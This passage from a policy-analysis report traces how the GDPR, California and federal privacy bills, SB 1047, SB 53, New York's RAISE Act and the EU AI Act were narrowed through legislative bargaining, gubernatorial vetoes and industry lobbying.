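Most of the cuts were to companies' duties. Consent now has to be explicit only in certain cases, such as for sensitive data. Otherwise it only has to be "unambiguous", a term that companies had interpreted loosely under the 1995 directive. Privacy groups need a person's permission to complain on their behalf, unless national law lets them act without it. Member states also gained many exceptions, which undermined the aim of having one set of rules. EDRi counted 48 in the Council's draft.

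The Commission also lost power. Its proposal would have let it fill in details of the law in 26 areas, but the Council cut that to one. *EU Politics and the Making of the General Data Protection Regulation* concludes that national authorities gained at the Commission's expense. This shift made the law less uniform but not necessarily weaker.

The Commission wanted companies to report data breaches to the authorities within 24 hours, and the final law allows 72. This change arguably repaired the law rather than narrowed it, because EDRi, which wanted a strict law, had itself suggested 72 hours.

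The final law kept the proposal's coverage of foreign companies and its duty to make the most private settings the default. It also gave the board of national authorities the power to make binding decisions. The maximum fine was higher than in the proposal. Parliament had voted for €100 million or 5% of turnover (Internet Policy Review's *European Parliament decides for single data protection standard*), and the final law set the maximum at €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum was €1 billion in the proposal, €2.5 billion in Parliament's version and €2 billion in the final law.

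A fine may be easier to defend in a negotiation than a duty. Voters can understand a cut in the fine from 4% to 2%, and a politician who proposes it has to explain why. Few people will notice a clause that lets companies judge for themselves how risky their work is, although the clause may affect more of what those companies do.

### How a ballot measure produced a law in a week

California had no comparable law when Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million to get a privacy measure onto the November 2018 ballot. Supporters needed about 366,000 signatures and collected more than 600,000. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Verizon and Comcast each gave $200,000 to a campaign against the measure, though Facebook withdrew its support in April 2018, after the news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

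Sponsors of a California ballot measure can withdraw it until a set deadline, which was 28 June in 2018. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his if the legislature passed an acceptable law first. On 21 June legislators replaced the text of AB 375, a bill on internet providers that had stalled the year before. Both houses passed the new version on 28 June with no votes against, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it that day.

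Each side gave something up:

- The ballot measure would have let people sue over any violation, for at least $1,000 each. The act let them sue only over certain data breaches, usually for $100 to $750, and left everything else to the state attorney general.
- The act gave people a right to have their data deleted, which the measure hadn't included. It also covered more companies, because it applied from $25 million in annual revenue instead of $50 million.
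- Legislators would have needed 70% of each house to amend the measure, but could change the act by a simple majority.

The first concession mattered most to companies because it made them less likely to face a case, even though they could owe more under the act. If a company broke the rules for 100,000 people, they could together have claimed $100 million under the measure, while the attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per violation, or $250 million, under the act. But the attorney general has a limited staff and many other laws to enforce, whereas any law firm could have brought a case under the measure.

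The last concession gave companies a chance to weaken the law before it took effect in January 2020. They won some exemptions in 2019, including a temporary one for data about employees, but the main rights survived. Privacy advocates had no more success in strengthening the law. The attorney general backed a bill to let people sue over any violation, but it died in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May.

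Mactaggart then went back to the ballot. In November 2020, 56% of voters approved Proposition 24, which created a state privacy agency, added a right to correct data and limited the use of sensitive information. It exempted some smaller firms by raising one coverage threshold from 50,000 consumers to 100,000, and it left the right to sue largely as it was. Legislators can amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. Privacy advocates disagreed about whether it was an improvement, and the American Civil Liberties Union's California branches opposed it.

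The earlier prediction that a weak first law makes a stronger second one harder to pass therefore held only in the legislature, where the 2019 bill failed. The 2020 measure passed because it went directly to voters.

### Why 53 votes to 2 wasn't enough

Two disputes had blocked a national privacy law for years. Republicans and most companies wanted federal rules to override state ones and opposed letting individuals sue. Most Democrats took the opposite view on both.

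The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have overridden most state privacy laws, with exceptions such as Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans, in exchange for giving individuals a limited right to sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee strengthened the bill before approving it. The committee cut the wait before people could sue from four years to two and allowed California's new privacy agency to enforce the federal rules.

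Both votes against the bill in committee came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. They objected that it would replace their state's law and stop California from passing stricter rules later. Governor Newsom, the state's privacy agency and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, also objected. In September 2022 Pelosi said the bill didn't guarantee the same protections as California's law, and the House never voted on it. The bill faced another obstacle in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the commerce committee, considered its enforcement too weak.

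Cantwell helped write the next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee. Their April 2024 draft still overrode most state laws but let people sue sooner. That won over Cantwell, but Republicans now controlled the House, and their leaders disliked the right to sue. In June the sponsors removed sections on discrimination and automated decisions, hoping to gain Republican support. Civil rights groups then withdrew their backing, and the Republican leaders still objected. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee vote minutes before it was due, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

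This fits the earlier prediction about concessions, because the leaders' main complaint was about lawsuits, which the sponsors had kept.

### The bills that companies preferred

While Congress was stuck, companies promoted a milder kind of state law. The template was a Washington State bill, supported by Microsoft, that would have given people rights over their data but left enforcement to the attorney general. It failed there several times from 2019 onwards, largely because many state House members wanted individuals to be able to sue.

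Virginia passed a similar law in early 2021. Reuters reported later that year that an Amazon lobbyist had given a draft to the senator who introduced it. The Markup, a news site, found privacy bills in 14 states that followed the same industry-backed framework or a weaker one. By the end of 2024, about 19 states had general privacy laws, but only California's let individuals sue, and only over data breaches. In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a bill with a limited right to sue, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, citing that provision among others.

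These laws give some support to the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) that large technology companies tend to shape the laws meant to restrain them. But similar texts don't prove that companies wrote them all, because legislators often borrow from neighbouring states, and a familiar text is easier to defend and cheaper to comply with. Some states also made the template stricter. Maryland's 2024 law, for example, sharply limits what data companies may collect.

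Milder state laws, such as Virginia's, may have hurt the federal bills. A company that expects other states to copy California has a good reason to accept a national law, even one that allows lawsuits. If they copy Virginia instead, the company can tolerate the differences between state laws and wait for a federal law more favorable to it.

### Did the threat matter more than the coalition?

| Feature | GDPR: 2012 proposal to 2016 law | California: 2018 act to 2020 measure | Federal bill, 2022: June draft to committee version |
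|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Much the same | Some smaller firms exempt | Much the same |
| What they must do | Weaker: consent less often explicit; some duties depend on risk | Stronger: correct data on request; limit use of sensitive data | Much the same |
| How it is enforced | Stronger: fines up to 4% of turnover, not 2% | Stronger: new privacy agency | Stronger: individuals may sue after two years, not four |
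| When it applies | Much the same: two years after adoption | New duties mostly from 2023 | Much the same |
| Which other laws it displaces | National laws, but with more exceptions | City and county rules, as before | Most state privacy laws, as before |

California's 2018 privacy act is the best evidence that the threat of a worse alternative can change whether a bill passes. The same legislature had let AB 375 stall in 2017, then passed a much broader version unanimously once the ballot measure was ready. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, and the GDPR, which took effect that May, may explain why legislators wanted a privacy law, but not why they passed one on the last day that Mactaggart could withdraw the measure. Many of the votes came from legislators who would probably have opposed the bill without that threat, so the unanimous vote doesn't show that a large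 coalition caused the success.

The federal bill of 2022 had the larger coalition before any floor vote, but the people who could stop it faced no comparable threat if it failed. Californians would keep a law they preferred, and companies would face a set of state laws that was inconvenient but mostly mild. A simpler explanation for the bill's failure is that the 53 votes didn't include the Speaker or the chair of the Senate committee. The two explanations are compatible, because the threat of a worse alternative works by changing what people in those positions will accept.

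The GDPR fits this pattern less well. Companies disliked having to follow 28 sets of national rules, so they stood to lose something if it failed, but few would have said the existing law was worse than the one Parliament wanted. An experienced rapporteur, a scandal and governments' own interests seem to have mattered more.

Such a threat can also fail. The prospect of EPA rules on greenhouse gases didn't get a climate bill through Congress in 2010. Republicans could still hope to block those rules, whereas Mactaggart's opponents faced a measure that had already qualified for the ballot, with a fixed date and little hope of amending it if it passed. Sponsors of an AI bill could also threaten a ballot measure in the states that allow them, but they would need several million dollars and a measure that companies believed voters would approve. They couldn't use this threat to press Congress,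 because US federal law doesn't allow national ballot measures.

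## California and New York's frontier AI bills, version by version

In both California and New York, legislators passed an ambitious frontier AI bill by a wide margin, but the state ended up with a weaker law that its governor would accept. Opponents of these first bills faced no threat of a ballot measure, so a governor who disliked a bill could refuse to sign it without risking a worse law passed by voters. The cuts mainly weakened the requirements for developers and the consequences of breaking them, and did much less to change which developers the law covers.

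### What SB 1047 first required

The California State Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February 2024, applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) in 2024, and to any model likely to perform about as well. Developers usually need less computation each year to match a given level of performance, so the bill would have covered models trained with progressively less computation.

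Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If so, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most other duties. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan with tests that outsiders could repeat. It couldn't train the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

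The bill created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to review the certifications, write safety standards and charge fees. The attorney general had to sue any developer that appeared to be breaking the law. Courts could impose fines of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. They could also order the developer to delete the model if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Other clauses had little to do with catastrophes, such as one requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

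### Stricter in June, looser in August

The bill's first version mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate". In June the California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed requiring them starting in 2028. It also proposed ending the exemption for developers that had ruled out danger, so that every covered model would need a safety plan.

Other changes narrowed the bill. By 3 July the California State Senate's renamed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a new model only if the computing power to train it cost over $100 million. The maximum fine now depended only on computing costs. For a developer that spent $200 million on computing and $50 million on data and other non-labour costs, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $25 million to $20 million.

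The biggest cuts came in August. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had written to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, that it didn't support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted the state to let companies write their own safety plans, and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a disaster.

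The committee approved the bill on 15 August with many of these changes. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the text that the California State Senate sent to Newsom.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another state agency |
| Allow action before harm only over missing plans, false statements or imminent danger | Allowed fines on developers for safety violations only after harm or an imminent threat; kept court orders for any violation |
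| Consider the quality of a company's plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Agreed |
| Remove references to perjury | Agreed |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy |
| Drop the uniform price lists | Agreed |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Cover people who adapt another company's model only if they spend $10 million or 10% of its original cost, whichever is higher | Set the minimum at $10 million |
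| Remove whistleblower duties involving contractors | Kept most of them, but let contractors' staff use the developer's reporting system |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit at 72 hours |

These ideas came from others as well as Anthropic. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin says that startups and larger companies objected to price lists, and that other critics feared the new division would be too large. The $10 million minimum was meant to reassure people who adapt open models. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, and had an interest in presenting the cuts as sensible fixes.

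Some of the changes fixed problems in the bill. The February version defined a shutdown as stopping every copy of a model in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", which could be read to include copies that other people had downloaded. The final text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. The duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety became a duty to take "reasonable care", which depends on how carefully the developer acted. Calvin explains this change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

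The limit on fines weakened the bill. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek millions of dollars from a developer that released a model without a safety plan. The final text allowed such a fine only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, although a court could still order the developer to write the plan. Legislators seem to have limited fines more than Anthropic asked, because Anthropic had accepted enforcement against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan.

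The August amendments also made the bill stricter in two ways. Successive official digests in CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) show that the start date for audits moved from 2028 to 2026. The amended bill also required developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of only sending them to the state.

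### The concessions won over few opponents

On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain of this. It also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, saying they had taken too long to remove unnecessary burdens.

Other opponents did not change their position. The same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and warned that the bill could drive companies out of California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and urged a veto. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". They could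 not vote on the bill, but they belonged to Newsom's party and had already asked him to veto it.

Amendments could satisfy critics of particular clauses, as Anthropic's shift suggests they did, but not opponents who thought California shouldn't regulate frontier models at all. The sponsors might have had fewer opponents to win back if they had left out the price lists and the perjury clause from the start. But OpenAI and the Chamber still had fundamental objections after those clauses were gone, so better drafting alone probably wouldn't have divided the industry evenly.

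The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. After the cuts, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day. Senate opposition therefore grew even though the bill had been cut back, presumably because it had become much better known. The August changes may still have been necessary to get the bill through the appropriations committee, which could have blocked it by leaving it on the suspense file.

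The 30 senators were enough to override a veto, which takes 27. The 48 Assembly members were six short.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom began the veto message by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then made three main criticisms:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This could give the public "a false sense of security".
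- It ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.
- It wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

Newsom rejected the broader argument against state regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress didn't act.

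The first criticism is unlikely to have been a decisive reason. It implies that the bill should have covered more models, yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and keeps its main duties for companies with high revenue. SB 53 also doesn't take into account how people use a model. The criticism about evidence fits his later behaviour better, because he commissioned an expert report before signing anything. He may also have had reasons that he didn't publish, such as opposition from Californian technology companies and senior Democrats.

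Calvin, quoted in a press release from the California State Senate, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public’s safety".

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that AI experts would help the state develop safeguards (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. It also favoured protecting whistleblowers and making more use of outside evaluators, but didn't endorse any bill.

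Wiener tried again in early 2025 with a much narrower bill, SB 53. The first version protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre for researchers, two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047. In July, after the expert report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. He also added a requirement that large developers hire outside auditors every year, starting in 2030.

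The September text no longer included the audit duty. Developers now only have to describe how they use outside evaluators, and a developer that uses none can comply by disclosing that. The text also limited the main duties to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gave smaller ones lighter duties.

The revenue threshold protects small companies, but it could exempt a dangerous one from the main duties. Suppose a startup raises $3 billion, spends $1 billion training a powerful model, and has no customers yet. SB 1047 would have covered that model in full because of its computing cost. Under SB 53, the startup would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

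SB 53 creates no new liability for the harm an AI model causes. People harmed by one can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but the act omits SB 1047's link between a developer's liability and the quality of its safety plan. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish its plan, breaks it, makes false statements about it or fails to report an incident. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had requested for SB 1047, but 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

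Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, praising it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The Senate gave the weaker bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, almost the same margin as for SB 1047, but this time the governor signed it.

The cuts probably mattered most in Newsom's decision to sign, but three other things might each have made him more willing. The expert report gave him a reason to change his position, another year of AI progress had passed, and Congress had still not acted.

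### New York starts from SB 1047 and ends near SB 53

Legislators in other states copied SB 1047 even after Newsom vetoed it. The opening findings of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* repeat SB 1047's wording.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also drew on SB 1047. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025. It used that bill's term "safety and security protocol", its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The first version also required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

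Both of those provisions were gone when the legislature passed the bill in June, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. It was still stronger than SB 53. Developers couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered some cheaper models trained on a frontier model's outputs.

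The bill then needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. In early December she proposed replacing most of its text with language from SB 53. New York governors often agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to pass a chapter amendment, a separate bill that changes the new law. Hochul signed the act on those terms later that month and signed the amendments in March 2026.

This two-step process explains why summaries of the act differ. The text Hochul signed in December still had fines of $10 million and $30 million, while her announcement described the agreed changes, which reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The changes also removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, replaced the computing-cost threshold with SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, and moved the start date to January 2027.

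The sponsors kept some of what distinguished their bill from California's. Developers in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and the maximum penalty for repeat violations is three times California's. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. Hochul therefore accepted a stronger law than the one she first proposed.

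Copying from California helped both sides in New York. Bores and Gounardes could work from SB 1047, which had been tested even though it failed. Hochul could use SB 53 as a ready-made alternative that the largest developers already had to follow. A governor who wants a weaker bill is in a stronger position when another large state has just enacted one.

### The frontier bills compared

| Feature | SB 1047, as introduced | SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
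|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations in 2024, or similarly capable; cloud companies | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing; cloud companies | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Main duties for frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
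| What they must do | Rule out dangerous abilities or adopt safeguards; report incidents in 72 hours | Take reasonable care; publish a safety plan; hire auditors; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Publish a safety plan; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents in 72 hours |
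| How it is enforced | New state division; fines of up to 10% of development cost, then 30%; deletion of models | Fines of up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat; damages; court orders | Fines of up to $1 million | Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million; new state office |
| When it applies | January 2025 | January 2025; audits and most fines from 2026 | January 2026 | 90 days after signature | January 2027 |
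| Which other laws it displaces | None | None | Local rules from 2025 onwards on the same risks | None | No other state laws |

The laws that passed still cover most of the leading developers, so comparing coverage alone would show little narrowing. The largest changes are in the second and third rows. Neither state now bars a developer from releasing a dangerous model, requires an outside audit, or makes a developer liable for harm because its safety plan was poor.

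California's law on training data narrowed similarly, although it isn't a frontier bill. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin's AB 2013, which Newsom signed the day before he vetoed SB 1047, initially applied to AI systems in general. The final act covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of the data they used. It sets no fines of its own, and a company can describe its data in very general terms and argue that it has complied. Elon Musk's company xAI still sued in December 2025 to overturn the act, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

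### Did the cuts remove the point?

SB 53 does not count as a law that passed largely intact, because its main duty is to disclose what a company does about catastrophic harm, whereas SB 1047's was to prevent that harm. A company can comply with SB 53 with a weak plan, as long as it publishes the plan and follows it. Promising little may even be safer, because each added promise is another the company could be fined for breaking.

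Anthropic had described this problem in its August 2024 letter to Newsom. It listed three essential elements of a good law: openness about safety practices, incentives to make those practices effective, and few unnecessary burdens. It warned that with openness alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 provides the first and third elements but little of the second, and Anthropic endorsed it anyway. A company can reasonably prefer part of what it wanted to nothing, so the endorsement is poor evidence that the law is strong enough.

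The fines are also small relative to company revenue. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, and a far smaller share for the largest.

In one respect, however, SB 53 is easier to enforce than the final SB 1047, because the state needn't wait for harm. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing and never publishes a safety plan. If there is a 1% chance that this leads to harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047's maximum fine of $20 million amounts to an expected cost of $200,000. If there is a 50% chance that the attorney general acts under SB 53, its maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected cost of $500,000. SB 53 could therefore do more to make companies publish their plans. But it does much less to deter a catastrophe, after which SB 1047 would also have allowed the attorney general to recover damages.

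The evidence that the bills had to be cut to become law is strongest in New York, where Hochul asked for the cuts before signing. It is less direct in California, because Newsom never published a list of changes that would have made SB 1047 acceptable. In both states, the cuts would have been needed to get the governor's signature rather than votes, since legislators had already passed the stronger bills. Most of SB 1047's August concessions went to companies and other critics, and they didn't save the bill. This supports the prediction that concessions help only if they matter to someone whose consent the bill needs.

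Whether legislators gave up too much to pass these laws depends partly on what comes next. If the laws satisfy governors, the spatial model implies that stronger ones will be harder to pass. But legislators could also use the published plans and incident reports the laws produce as evidence for stricter rules. The Illinois bill that kept outside evaluators suggests that a weak law in one state needn't stop legislators in another from proposing a stronger one. Neither California nor New York has yet replaced its law with a stronger one.

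## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law, before and after adoption

California and New York cut back their frontier AI bills to get a governor's signature. The EU and Colorado adopted ambitious AI laws in 2024, then changed them before their main duties took effect. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, 47 days before it was due to take effect. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI but kept its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and include frontier models.

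### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated the uses of AI but largely did not cover the models behind them. It would have imposed strict duties on a company that screened job applicants with AI and almost none on one that ran a spam filter. Leaving out the models created a gap, because thousands of products can rely on the same model. Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the rules that later filled the gap.

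National governments acted first. Slovenia raised the issue of general-purpose systems in November 2021 while it chaired the Council, and France pursued it in 2022. Late that year, the Council agreed to place some duties on developers of these systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. In March 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, Parliament's two rapporteurs proposed a much stricter rule, under which any system that wrote complex text without human oversight would count as high-risk. A company that substantially modified a general-purpose system would have had the same duties as its developer. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) interpreted this as covering Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner.

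Parliament settled on something milder in June 2023. It created a separate category for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. Their developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, but the models wouldn't automatically count as high-risk. By October, negotiators in the trilogues were discussing an extra tier for the most capable models, with regular checks by independent auditors. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes an estimate that this tier would have covered about ten developers.

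### France, Germany and Italy object

In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023)). Developers would have faced no penalties at first, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). The three governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology itself. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over this position. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules (Taylor Wessing, 2023).

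France, Germany and Italy needed only one ally to block the act, because four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population can stop a law in the Council, and these three have nearly half. Parliament was also short of time, because elections were due in June 2024 and the act was at risk if the talks ran past them. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks.

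| Stage | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None written for them |
| Council position, late 2022 | Some high-risk duties, with details to follow |
| Rapporteurs' proposal, March 2023 | Systems that write complex text count as high-risk |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Developers of all foundation models must assess and reduce risks |
| Draft compromise, October 2023 | Outside audits for the most capable models |
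| Joint paper, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, without penalties at first |
| Final act, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for those with "systemic risk" |

Only models with systemic risk carry substantial risk-management duties, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. A model falls into this group if it matches the abilities of the most advanced models, and the act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold, although *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls the computation figure the most concrete of the tests. Open-source developers whose models fall outside the group only have to meet the copyright duties and publish a summary of their training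 data.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) complained that GPT-4 was the only system that met the computation threshold when Parliament was about to approve the act. That meant far fewer developers than the ten covered by the October draft, but a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computation.

The final version of the EU AI Act required more than the first, which had no rules written for general-purpose models. But it required less than Parliament's June 2023 position, because most developers no longer had to assess risks.

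### What the lobbying records can prove

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns for stricter rules, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October. Two-thirds were with companies or trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Of senior Commission officials' 97 meetings on AI, 84 (87%) were with industry, though the group later put the 2023 figure at 78%. These counts measure access and don't include what anyone asked for or got.

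Documents that the group obtained from the Swedish government show that Meta sent member states a 134-page copy of the negotiators' four-column document, with Meta's own wording in the column meant for the compromise. They also show that on 13 October 2023 Microsoft sent out an "updated position" asking for rules on only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a top tier. Microsoft seems to have known what was happening in the confidential talks.

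The reporter Billy Perrigo obtained a paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022 (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). The table compares requests from this and other lobbying papers with the final act.

| Who asked | Request | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2022 | Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Agreed |
| Aleph Alpha, 2023 | Regulate applications, not models | Refused |
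| Google, September 2023 | Cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Refused |
| Microsoft, September 2023 | Remove references to independent experts | Agreed: outside evaluation isn't mandatory |
| Google and Microsoft, 2023 | Drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Refused: developers must publish a summary of training content |
| Microsoft, October 2023 | Put duties only on the most capable models | Partly: basic duties apply to the others too |
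| Google, October 2023 | Reject the tier for advanced models | Refused |

The companies look far more powerful if only their successful requests are counted than they do in the full list. The list is incomplete, and some rows matter more than others. For example, developers probably gained more by escaping the high-risk category than they lost by having to summarize their training data.

A request may match the final text without having caused it. OpenAI had wanted to remove an amendment that would have classed AI systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work, and Perrigo found that Parliament's June 2023 text lacked it. "They got what they asked for," an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But the rapporteurs made a similar proposal six months after OpenAI sent its paper, so the paper hadn't settled the question. Google and Microsoft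 had made the same argument as OpenAI, and conservative members of Parliament thought the proposal would cover many harmless activities. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request.

Evidence of influence is stronger when a request is specific, comes before the matching text and has no other obvious source. Researchers also need to know how often texts match without any influence. The scale of *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) might help, since it compares thousands of position papers with members' speeches and draws on 104,996 amendments to 347 laws. But even a consistent match could mean only that a member and a company agree. Counting press reports of influence has a similar weakness, because a news story can't establish what the law would otherwise have required. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and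 oversight* describes 249 apparent cases of corporate influence in 100 news stories, some of them about the AI Act talks.

The most plausible case of influence involves two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral had only 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. O had called for more regulation while in office in 2022, but a year later he helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its argument that the act should regulate applications and not models became the German government's position.

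The German government may have wanted to help its AI industry anyway. An economy ministry memo from April 2023, before those meetings, recommended making the ministry more visible on AI. Still, the start-ups had the attention of governments whose consent the act needed, and American companies found that attention harder to get. Mistral's chief executive later called the final act "perfectly manageable for us".

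### The code of practice as a second negotiation

The act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply until technical standards exist. This gave companies a second chance to influence the rules, much as You's research on lobbying after enactment would predict.

Independent experts led the drafting, which had nearly 1,000 participants. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the developers had their own workshops with the experts. Other participants had to submit questions through an app, and the organisers normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

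The second draft of the code required developers to check whether their models could cause large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this check to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The third draft also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The identical wording strongly suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied the same source. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters may have accepted the argument that the code went further than the act.

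Developers also had leverage because signing was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without major changes, and a code that no large developer signed would have been nearly useless. The US government also wrote to the Commission opposing the code (Kroet (2025), *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

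This leverage had limits, because the act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. A developer that refuses has to prove by other means that it complies. More than twenty companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

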